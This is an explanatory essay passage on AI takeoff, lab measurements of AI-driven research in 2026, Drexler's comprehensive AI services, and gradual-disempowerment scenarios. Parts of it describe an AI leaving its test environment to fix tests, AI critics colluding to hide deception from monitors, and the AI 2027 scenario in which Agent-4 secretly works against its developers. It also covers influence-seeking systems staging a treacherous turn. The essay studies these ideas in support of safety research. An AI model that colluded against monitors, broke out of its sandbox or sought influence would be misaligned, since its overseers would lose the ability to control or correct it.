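If the 90 refers to software efficiency, the leader gets 90 times as much work out of each chip, and a rival with ten times as many chips would cut the advantage to a factor of nine. Even a company with 90 times as much AI labour as its nearest competitor might be unable to seize a power station. Decisive strategic advantage concerns conflict, so anyone who infers it from an efficiency ratio still has to explain what the leader would do with the extra work.

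### How rivals catch up

The example has so far kept the rival exactly three months behind, but in practice followers can catch up by learning from leaders. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model with open weights, so anyone could download and build on it. Companies can also train their models on the answers of a competitor's model. Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Stealing a model's weights erases the lead in that model at once, although the leader may already be working on the next one.

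The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and back. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April. The best score was rising by 14 points a year, so o3's 2.5-point lead over Gemini was equal to about two months of progress, and the two models' margins of error overlapped.

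All of this takes time, though, and a fast takeoff leaves less of it. Hiring a rival's engineer takes months. Copying released models works only if the leader releases its own, and a company whose AI is most valuable as a researcher has a reason not to. As Bostrom noted, the outcome depends on whether imitation speeds up as much as research does. A follower with good AI could use it to work out what the leader has done, and companies worry about this. When the evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic in 2026, Anthropic removed details from the public report that it thought "could accelerate other AI developers".

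Whether one system gets far ahead also depends on which part of AI development speeds up. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a loop in software alone, a loop that also includes chip design, and a full-stack loop that also includes building the chips and the factories. A company could run the software loop by itself, on chips it already has, so they expect this loop to concentrate power in one company or country. A full-stack explosion, which is close to what Hanson had in mind, would need suppliers in many countries and industries, so power would be more spread out.

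### What the companies measured in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, there was data on some of these questions. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Because Claude also did the grading, any bias in how it judges its own contribution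 would affect the whole index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measured how often AI agents finished delegated tasks without help. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives the main figures. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the AI had not improved. Each day, the average researcher's agents together ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays.

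Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained that agents had poor research judgment. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's earlier September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided what to pursue and what to stop.

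Neither company's figures show directly that AI is improving faster. The best evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the results in some detail. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

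Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The tests consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of them. The redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to trust METR for a good part of the argument. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That reading of the evidence seems right to me, though I would like to see the bottleneck analysis independently checked.

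### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the rate of AI progress, this implies that it has multiplied researchers' effective labour by much more than two (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and compute is growing no faster than before. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double; if algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, the figure is two and a half. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If those matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments has not sped up, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much faster algorithms must improve, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her guess to about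 ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

The same calculation shows how much chips limit progress, since a tenfold gain in labour produced only a twofold gain in progress. Thomas Kwa, who also works at METR, has examined a related limit on how much faster coding speeds up research. If half of a researcher's job isn't coding and nothing can replace that half, then even instant, free code can at most double what the researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

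Informed people had not expected AI research to speed up so much so soon. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, noted significant disagreement about the effects of using AI to do AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

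These figures are weak evidence of how far apart the leading developers are. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Public scores may therefore understate the lead of whichever company is holding the most back, and outsiders can't currently tell which company that is. But OpenAI and Anthropic both reported rapid growth in AI-run research within the same few months, which looks more like both companies speeding up than one pulling far ahead.

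### AI 2027

The best-known account of one company pulling ahead is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. Its first such model, Agent-1, speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%. China steals the weights of Agent-2 early in 2027, but it has fewer chips and stays behind. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for experiments.

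The Chinese company is now about two months behind. Research is moving at fifty times the old pace, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, and neither side feels able to slow down. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In one ending they keep using Agent-4, it builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other they restrict Agent-4 and return to an older, more transparent design, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

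Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely than 2027 when the scenario came out. In December 2025 the team published a new model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI that could not yet do the whole job to speed up research less. METR's assessment points to a larger speedup. Cotra thinks it implies much shorter timelines than the team had projected, and Mowshowitz puts the actual pace several months ahead of the original scenario. Both describe the most dramatic extrapolation, to superintelligence or full self-improvement within about a year, as naive. It assumes that the trend continues through parts of research that AI cannot yet do alone.

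### Whose lead would it be?

The two growth equations don't include agents, so they would be the same whether one mind did all the research or a million AI systems did it for rival employers. Davidson and Houlden picture their explosion as a population of AI researchers that grows from 30,000 to 30 million. The lead belongs first to the company that owns the chips.

*AI 2027* also assumes that the copies of Agent-4 at that company share a goal and work together to protect it, which makes them a single dangerous agent. Fast research does not by itself give copies a shared goal, and neither does a common origin, as Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks showed. A better argument for unity is that when one generation of AI trains the next, a flaw or hidden preference can pass to every copy of the successor, and people trying to keep up with a fast schedule are less likely to catch it.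 That makes correlated failure more likely and a common purpose at least possible.

The lead can be dangerous even if the AI is aligned. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the AI follows its instructions, and the danger comes from the people who give them.

For now, people inside the companies can notice and intervene, since they choose the research and approve what gets deployed. Outsiders depend on visits like METR's, which may take too long if growth speeds up. Software that became twice as good every six months would improve by about a third during an eleven-week assessment, but with doublings every two weeks it would end up 45 times better.

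## Comprehensive AI services: Drexler's alternative to the single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that superhuman ability will probably arrive as a growing collection of services, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services. He based this view on the point that AI can speed up AI research without any one machine rewriting itself, because thousands of separate AI systems could each do a small part of the work. He also argued that people who study AI risk had paid too much attention to the single superintelligent agent.

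Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A machine translator, for example, takes in text and puts out text. It would translate better if it knew more psychology, history and engineering, and there is no obvious point at which more knowledge stops helping. But its task is only to translate the text it is given. A translator that spent time planning how to acquire more computers would be slower and no more accurate, so developers who train for speed and quality would tend to remove such planning. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the same point about Google Translate, noting that a superhuman version would still be a translation app.

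Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against the other half of Bostrom's case, the instrumental convergence thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a bounded goal, such as translating one page by noon. Instrumental convergence applies to goals that extend far into the future, and Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks are bounded or can easily be made so.

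### How a collection of services becomes general

AI research consists of tasks such as inventing training methods, choosing network designs, preparing data, testing, and collecting feedback from users. If AI can eventually do all human tasks, it can do these too. Developers will automate them one at a time, and each new tool will make the next easier to build. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. It has the same feedback loop as an intelligence explosion, but the improvement happens across a whole field of research, and no component has to modify itself.

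General ability comes from one service, which develops new services. If a client wants something no existing system can do, this service trains a new system or combines existing ones, so no single component has to be able to do everything. Some of the products can be agents, such as self-driving cars, but these agents do not direct the process that made them.

In engineering design, for example, one system might talk with the client and informally describe what the client wants. Another would turn that description into a technical specification. A third would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and a library would store useful results for later projects. Other systems would look for faults before people decide what to build. Human engineering firms divide the work in much the same way. Drexler argues that a single agent able to design a spacecraft would have to perform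 all these steps too, and that putting them inside one opaque machine would only make them harder to inspect.

He also separates learning from competence. A person learns by working, but a car maker can collect experience from its whole fleet, train a new driving system centrally, test it and send every car the same fixed version. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour, the car maker gets more than eleven years of driving experience, and no individual car needs to learn on the road. A system that stays fixed between releases is also easier to test, because people use the same version they tested.

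### Rational parts without a common goal

Sable's copies count as one AI because they work towards the same end. Drexler objects to the assumption that any group of highly capable AIs will become a single agent in this way.

The usual mathematical account of a rational agent comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to meet. A program that does nothing meets them, as does one that acts only once. A group may not meet them, though, even if every member does.

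A voting example makes this concrete. Suppose three planning services choose between plans X, Y and Z by majority vote.

- The first service ranks them X, Y, Z.
- The second ranks them Y, Z, X.
- The third ranks them Z, X, Y.

Two of the three services prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each service's preferences are consistent, but the group can't have a utility function because it would need u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which is impossible.

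This proves that a group of rational agents need not be a rational agent, but not that the group will stay that way. If this group pays a small fee for each change its majority prefers, it will swap Y for X, X for Z and Z for Y, and end up where it started with less money. Members who could negotiate would so have a reason to agree on one ranking, just as the two superintelligences in the earlier example had a reason to make a treaty. Drexler answers that many services can't negotiate. A fixed function from one text to another does not adapt its output to someone else's plan.

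A group of AI services can also be dangerous without having a utility function. Drexler accepts that a world full of such services would tend, as a whole, towards several of the goals that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have. People keep useful software running and protect it from tampering, competition improves technology, and successful services attract resources. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, by analogy with plants growing towards light, and compares the system to an economy or an ecosystem. This is a good reason not to attribute a will to the system, but less reason to think it safe, since an economy can harm people without having a will.

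### Why anyone would build a general agent

Drexler claims that general agents with open-ended goals would offer little that services cannot. People want someone to drive the car, prove the theorem or care for the patient, and none of these jobs requires every possible ability. Separate components are easier to test and replace, and a client can ask several of them for competing proposals. He nevertheless expects people to build general agents out of curiosity and ambition unless someone prevents it, and he says that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He hopes strong services will arrive first and help control whatever comes later.

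Drexler also expects people to keep making the important decisions. A missile defence system may have to react faster than any person can, but a government or company choosing a strategy usually has time to think. An AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer people several excellent options to choose from.

An adviser might still manipulate its client, and how developers score its advice affects whether it has a reason to. Suppose the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a plan worth 10 to them, and a 90 per cent chance of accepting a plan worth 8 because the adviser can present it more persuasively. An adviser scored on actual results compares 0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and recommends the worse plan. If developers instead score it on the result that would follow if the client accepted, it compares 10 with 8 and gains nothing from persuasion. This solves the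 problem in principle, but Drexler notes that competition may reward companies whose AI gives appealing advice, much as it rewards attention-grabbing but false news stories.

### When collusion fails

Developers could use other AIs to check the answers of an AI that might be untrustworthy, but the checkers might collude with it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect collusion. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile and that ordinary good engineering tends to disrupt it. He considers question-answering AI systems, assumes that each may want to deceive, and lists conditions that help or hinder them.

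| Factor | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | few have to take part | many have to take part | several systems propose rival answers |
| Defectors | partial collusion is enough | one defector can ruin it | many critics, any of which can expose a false answer |
| Similarity | they share histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict | critics whose objectives oppose the proposers' |
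| Repetition | they meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | each decision is separate and mostly hidden | fixed copies without memory of earlier problems |
| Common knowledge | all of them know the circumstances | they lack shared knowledge | each system gets only the information its task needs |

The benefit of using several critics depends on how similar they are. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive answer. If their decisions are independent, the probability that none of them exposes it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If all ten are copies that always make the same choice, the probability is 80 per cent, the same as with one critic.

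Many agent teams of 2026 look more like the second case. The writer and the reviewer often run on the same model, share a workspace and leave notes that later agents can read. Shen and colleagues found reviewers approving each other's work without objecting, which requires no secret agreement. The argument that collusion is fragile is therefore sound for the arrangement in the table's last column, but companies give up much of that arrangement when they want agents to remember earlier work and cooperate smoothly. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, discussed later, is a real test of the argument.

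In one worst-case argument, superintelligent systems would infer one another's existence and coordinate without needing to communicate. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer that some of the others are specialised critics with different knowledge and opposed roles, and would see that collusion is risky. This reply seems fair as long as developers can make the systems different, but it is weaker if every available system descends from the same few models.

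### The risks of a world of services

Drexler acknowledges that AI services carry risks. They would make it easier to build dangerous agents, since developing agents is a service, and they would give criminals and hostile states better tools. They could disrupt jobs, privacy and military security while doing exactly what their customers ask. They could also produce entertainment and propaganda that people welcome even though it harms them, and he suspects nobody has a good solution to this problem.

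Services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent, even though nobody designed it to. One of his examples needs only one reinforcement-learning system, meaning an AI that learns by trial and error to increase a score. Suppose its owner gives it access to the internet and to other AI services, and scores it by the money that flows into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The system would be pursuing an unbounded goal even if every service it used did only a bounded job.

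### Do tools turn into agents?

The best-known argument against keeping AI bounded predates Drexler's report. Holden Karnofsky had proposed "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, calculating and displaying a good route but leaving a person to decide whether to drive. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outperform tools both economically and intellectually.

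The economic argument is that people become the slow step. Suppose an AI takes an hour to do a job and a person takes five minutes to check it. Skipping the check saves about 8 per cent of the time. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the job takes six minutes, and skipping the check saves 45 per cent. The person may also contribute less as the AI improves. Gwern recounts that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, people went from choosing most of the moves to choosing among the computer's suggestions, and eventually to preparing openings, because their interventions had begun to lose games.

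The other argument is that acting makes an AI more capable. An AI that can choose which examples to study, how long to think and what to look up will learn more than one that passively receives data. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it had to play against itself to become superhuman.

This last argument weakens Drexler's case less than it seems to. He and Gwern cite some of the same research, in which reinforcement learning is used to design neural networks. Gwern counts each design choice as an action, and therefore as a benefit of agency, while Drexler counts the whole search as a bounded development task. A system that picks the most useful training images does act, but it needs no goals about what happens after the training run. Drexler's services can include agents, so evidence that agents outperform tools does not show that agents with unlimited goals outperform agents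 with limited ones.

The economic argument is harder to answer because it concerns the boundary itself. A customer who pays for a finished result will often prefer to set a broader task and check less. Drexler's distinction between fast tactical decisions (such as missile defence) and slow strategic ones (such as national strategy) helps at the top of a government, but most work falls somewhere in between.

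Planning poses a similar difficulty. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI for the best plan that uses its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop someone from connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connecting both to the internet. Shah answered that nobody would have trained the combination as a whole towards one long-term goal, and that people could still inspect the plan as it passed between the services. Dai was unconvinced, and also doubted that good services would have time to prepare defences before anyone built an agent.

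Dai's question is still relevant because the typical software agent of 2026 both makes plans and carries them out. People can still inspect the plan, as Shah said, but only if they have time to read it.

### One integrated system or many parts?

Shah's main objection was that he expected structured collections of services to come first, but unified systems to replace them once there was enough data and computing power. In computer vision and language, researchers had repeatedly built systems out of hand-designed parts, then found that one network trained on the whole task did better. He also worried about systems that keep learning or planning while people use them, which the separation of learning from competence does not cover. Drexler replied by email that integrated agents look simpler and more efficient only because the concept hides all their internal machinery.

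After this exchange, Shah divided the dispute into two questions. The first was whether advanced AI will consist of transparent modules or of opaque, integrated systems. The second was whether an integrated system would have long-term goals of its own. He and Drexler disagreed on the first, but Shah found it reasonable to think that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans.

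Richard Ngo's own criticism, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Much work is also hard to divide between services. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to divide that between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays.

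Even if each service is limited, something has to coordinate them. An overseer that assigns work to hundreds of services would need broad knowledge and perhaps plans that run for months. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the services to achieve that goal. Drexler would presumably build the overseer from bounded services too, but then its ability to compete would again depend on how well overseeing can be divided into bounded tasks.

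Ngo also expected companies to remove people who no longer improve the result. If a chief executive cannot improve the strategy that one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. The remaining system might then receive a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models. Although the two otherwise expected quite different machines, they agreed on a danger that comes from the incentives of the firm using an AI rather than from the AI's design.

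Ngo and Drexler continued to disagree about how advanced AI systems would be structured. When Alexander later described their positions as similar, Ngo corrected him in a comment that *Open Thread 208* reproduces, saying that Drexler relies on modularity, whereas he himself expects unified systems without modules.

### Drexler after large language models

OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report came out, and language models soon became general in a way he had not expected. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he said the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was far from anything he had anticipated.

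The largest change was that one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2019 Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. In 2023 he argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with further training or just instructions. But he conceded that the new models "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his claim that a single general system would be needlessly complex. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

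Language models gave him another reason for concern. They showed that intelligence can emerge without goals, but also that a system without its own goals can play a character that has them. Such a model might attempt something terrible because it is acting out a role, even if a rational analysis of its interests would predict otherwise. The theorem about groups and utility functions does not rule this out.

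Drexler now described his alternative as open agency, in which people get work done through an organisation of AI systems with different roles instead of one unified agent. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. From outside, one of these services would look much like a general agent that does what its users intend, but people could see and correct more of the process. He expected the main threat to be careless, power-hungry or malicious people.

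### The forecast and the systems of 2026

Drexler's forecast of how work would be organised has held up well. In many products, an AI agent called an orchestrator divides a large task among subagents and collects their results. A subagent may exist only long enough to search some documents or repair one function. AI research is also becoming automated much as he described, with some tasks far ahead of others in OpenAI's measurements. People still choose what research to pursue, which fits his expectation that they would move from technical work towards describing tasks and judging results. METR could find a marked acceleration at Anthropic without finding any single AI that was improving itself.

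His forecast about the components was much less accurate. The orchestrator and its subagents are often instances of the same general model, which developers train to carry out long tasks with tools. Shah and Ngo were right that broad training would beat a collection of narrow systems. The modules exist, but they differ mostly in the instructions, permissions and budgets that software gives each instance, so a company can turn a subagent into an orchestrator by changing a page of text.

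This matters for safety because some services are confined much more tightly than others. The old translator could only return text, while a coding subagent with access to a command line can do whatever that access allows, even if it was only told to repair one function. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model left its test environment to fix the broken tests it was meant to work on. The task was small and had a clear end, but gaining access was still useful for completing it. Shah had noted this exception in 2019 when he summarised why bounded services would not seek power.

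Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The o1 case supports a narrower conclusion, that an AI can be persistent and ingenious within a task. This can do serious damage, but it does not show that the AI has a goal that survives from one task to the next, as Sable's does. Drexler's position on the second part of Shah's division therefore remains defensible, but it has become harder to test because tasks are growing longer. Managing a project for three months is literally a bounded job, but an agent doing it has many of the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid interruption as an agent with no deadline.

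The economic pressure that Gwern described is also visible. Companies sell agents because customers want finished work, and reviewers struggle to keep up with what the agents produce. The result so far is a compromise that neither side quite predicted, in which very general models do narrow jobs within limits that their owners can loosen whenever it is profitable.

### Where the danger lies in a world of services

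In Drexler's model, no component needs to have a dangerous goal for harm to occur. The goal may belong to a customer, such as the owner who wants money in an account, or the system as a whole may tend toward harm that nobody intends. In either case, removing one service would change little, because another could do its job. But if someone uses the services to build an open-ended agent, the agent itself has the goal, and Bostrom's analysis applies to it.

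Capability is spread across many services, but a single company could own and run all of them, including the service that develops new ones. Drexler's technical alternative to a superintelligent agent is therefore compatible with an extreme concentration of human power.

Whether the services act as a single agent depends on how people build them. They probably would not if they had different origins, opposed roles and little shared memory. If a product is built from instances of one model, however, the instances are similar enough that their failures could be correlated, and a shared workspace can give them the communication they need to coordinate.

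Much of the harm would not require misaligned AI. A service that helps a criminal or keeps a user addicted may be doing what its developer or customer intended. Better alignment would still help with the money-maximiser, provided its owner did not want the power grid to fail.

The best places to notice trouble are the connections between services, where monitors can record which system requested what and stop a request before another system carries it out. This is the strongest practical advantage of Drexler's design over Sable, whose thoughts never leave a single mind in readable form. The advantage lasts only as long as the messages remain intelligible and somebody has the authority and time to act on them. A company that removes its reviewers to save 45 per cent of the time loses this advantage.

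## The production web and gradual disempowerment: harm without a rogue AI

Ngo and Drexler both worried about a company that hands its decisions to AI and gives it a goal such as maximising shareholder value. If most companies and governments did the same, people might lose control of the economy and the state even if no AI rebelled. Several researchers have developed versions of this scenario since 2019. They disagree about how much of the danger would remain once developers could make AI do what its users intend.

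### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two catastrophes that he considered more realistic than a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise.

The first comes from pursuing what people can measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for improving anything that has a score. A police force that rewards low crime figures will get AI that hides failures and suppresses complaints. Investors will own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. For a while people will notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually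 the systems will become too complicated for people to correct, and AI will take over that job, again guided by something easy to measure. Because people really will be getting richer, they may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

The second failure involves AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has reason to do well in training because that gets it deployed, and training may therefore select it along with AI that simply wants to do the job. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Influence-seeking systems behave well at first because being useful gains them influence. They have less reason to keep cooperating once society relies on automation too heavily to recover from many systems failing together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which the first breakdowns push other systems into conditions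 they weren't trained for. It could also happen quietly, with generals discovering that nothing carries out their orders.

One reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, and compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day. Another pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many commanders seized power without much coordination. This example makes a joint failure more believable, but the commanders could see that central authority had already weakened, and AI systems would need a similar signal.

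This second failure is Bostrom's treacherous turn carried out by many systems, so it requires misaligned AI. The first doesn't require any AI to seek power, but Christiano still counts it as an alignment failure because the AI pursues the measure instead of what its owner cares about. He also expected a very fast takeoff to produce the same two problems inside a single AI laboratory, before AI had spread through the economy.

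### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch described a catastrophe with no single culprit in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, rival software firms sell a management assistant that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also run their staff directly. Companies that let it do this negotiate faster and more inventively, and the others have to copy them or fall behind.

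The most automated companies, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, then start trading with one another. Together they can make almost anything without buying from outsiders, and Critch calls this network the production web. One member develops an assistant that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

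The public has plenty of goods, at prices so low that nobody can bring a competition case, which would require showing harm to consumers. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they used to audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or only appease it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer gain anything by pleasing people, and they go on producing, gradually using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

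Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules attract the new companies and stricter countries give way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is "robust" because it tends to continue if someone disturbs it, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. Friends walking to a restaurant are a harmless example. If one wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up, and different people can lead at different times. In the production web, competition to produce keeps the process going by rewarding whoever automates next.

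The harm does not depend on speed either. In a faster version, a company releases automated bargaining software on day one, the resulting organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and they begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Critch also gives war as an example. Two countries that deter each other by threatening annihilation can destroy everyone after a false alarm, whether software launches the retaliation or officers launch it on the software's advice. A more reliable detector or an end to the stand-off would help.

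The same choice exists for the production web. One could give every AI a strong preference against pushing people aside, or reduce the pressure to automate. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, but he argues that researchers concerned with catastrophe have put too little technical work into reducing the pressure.

### When institutions stop needing people

The production web explains how companies could stop needing people, but not why governments and culture would follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, offers an explanation. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People control them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work, attention and consent, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate.

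AI could remove this dependence one area at a time. In the economy, it would replace workers and then the people who decide what to produce. In culture, it would make most of what people read and watch, and it might become good at exploiting their weaknesses. In government, it would run an effective administration that no longer needs citizens to staff its offices or fund its budget.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a state collects 100 billion a year, with 70 billion from taxes on wages, 5 billion from AI firms and 25 billion from everything else. Twenty years later it collects 200 billion, with 20 billion from wages, 150 billion from AI firms and 30 billion from everything else.

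At the start, a general strike that stopped all wages for a month would cost the state 5.8 billion, or nearly 6 per cent of its revenue. Twenty years later, the same strike would cost it less than 1 per cent. If the AI firms threatened to move a third of their business abroad, the state would stand to lose 1.7 per cent of its revenue at the start and 25 per cent twenty years later. A finance minister who only wants to balance the budget will listen to the firms more carefully each year.

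Government spending would shift too. Suppose a school programme costs 10 billion and raises people's later wages by 50 billion. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets 15 billion back. If AI has reduced the wage gain to 10 billion, the state gets back only 3 billion, and power stations for data centres look like a better investment. Worse schools would leave people less able to compete with AI, which would reduce revenue from wage taxes further.

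Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. Firms that earn more can pay for more lobbying, and a government that depends on them has a reason to relax the rules on automation. If AI produces the news, people may come to regard all this as normal. The citizens of the invented state could still vote to divide the 150 billion among themselves, which would give each of them 7,500 a year if there were 20 million. But they would have almost no power left except voting, and they would be relying on officials who could govern comfortably without them.

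### Small harms that add up

Philosophers have asked whether such a slow decline counts as an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many lesser AI harms add up until they cross a critical threshold. People normally treat these harms as matters of ethics or social policy. In her scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations together weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

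Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts overlap but differ, since a society could lose control of its institutions while everything still runs smoothly, or collapse while people are nominally in charge. Chin puts both under gradual loss of control, which he classes as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. In his version, AI takes over paid work until people cannot afford to survive. Most of the protection then has to come after deployment, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

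Bales explains how separate harms could make each other worse. His polycrisis model makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their combined effect will be much greater than the sum of their separate effects, and the total will be large enough for an existential catastrophe. The second claim does most of the work. Bales supports it by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with any problem at all:

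- Unemployment and inequality produce people who want to overthrow the existing elite, and the conflict weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from much of the damage, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

These effects can reinforce one another. If disinformation raises unemployment, that may cause resentment, which may make people more open to disinformation. If each round of such a loop adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm, and if each round adds nine-tenths as much, the total is ten times the original. Bales therefore worries most about loops that fade slowly, but nobody has measured how fast these would fade.

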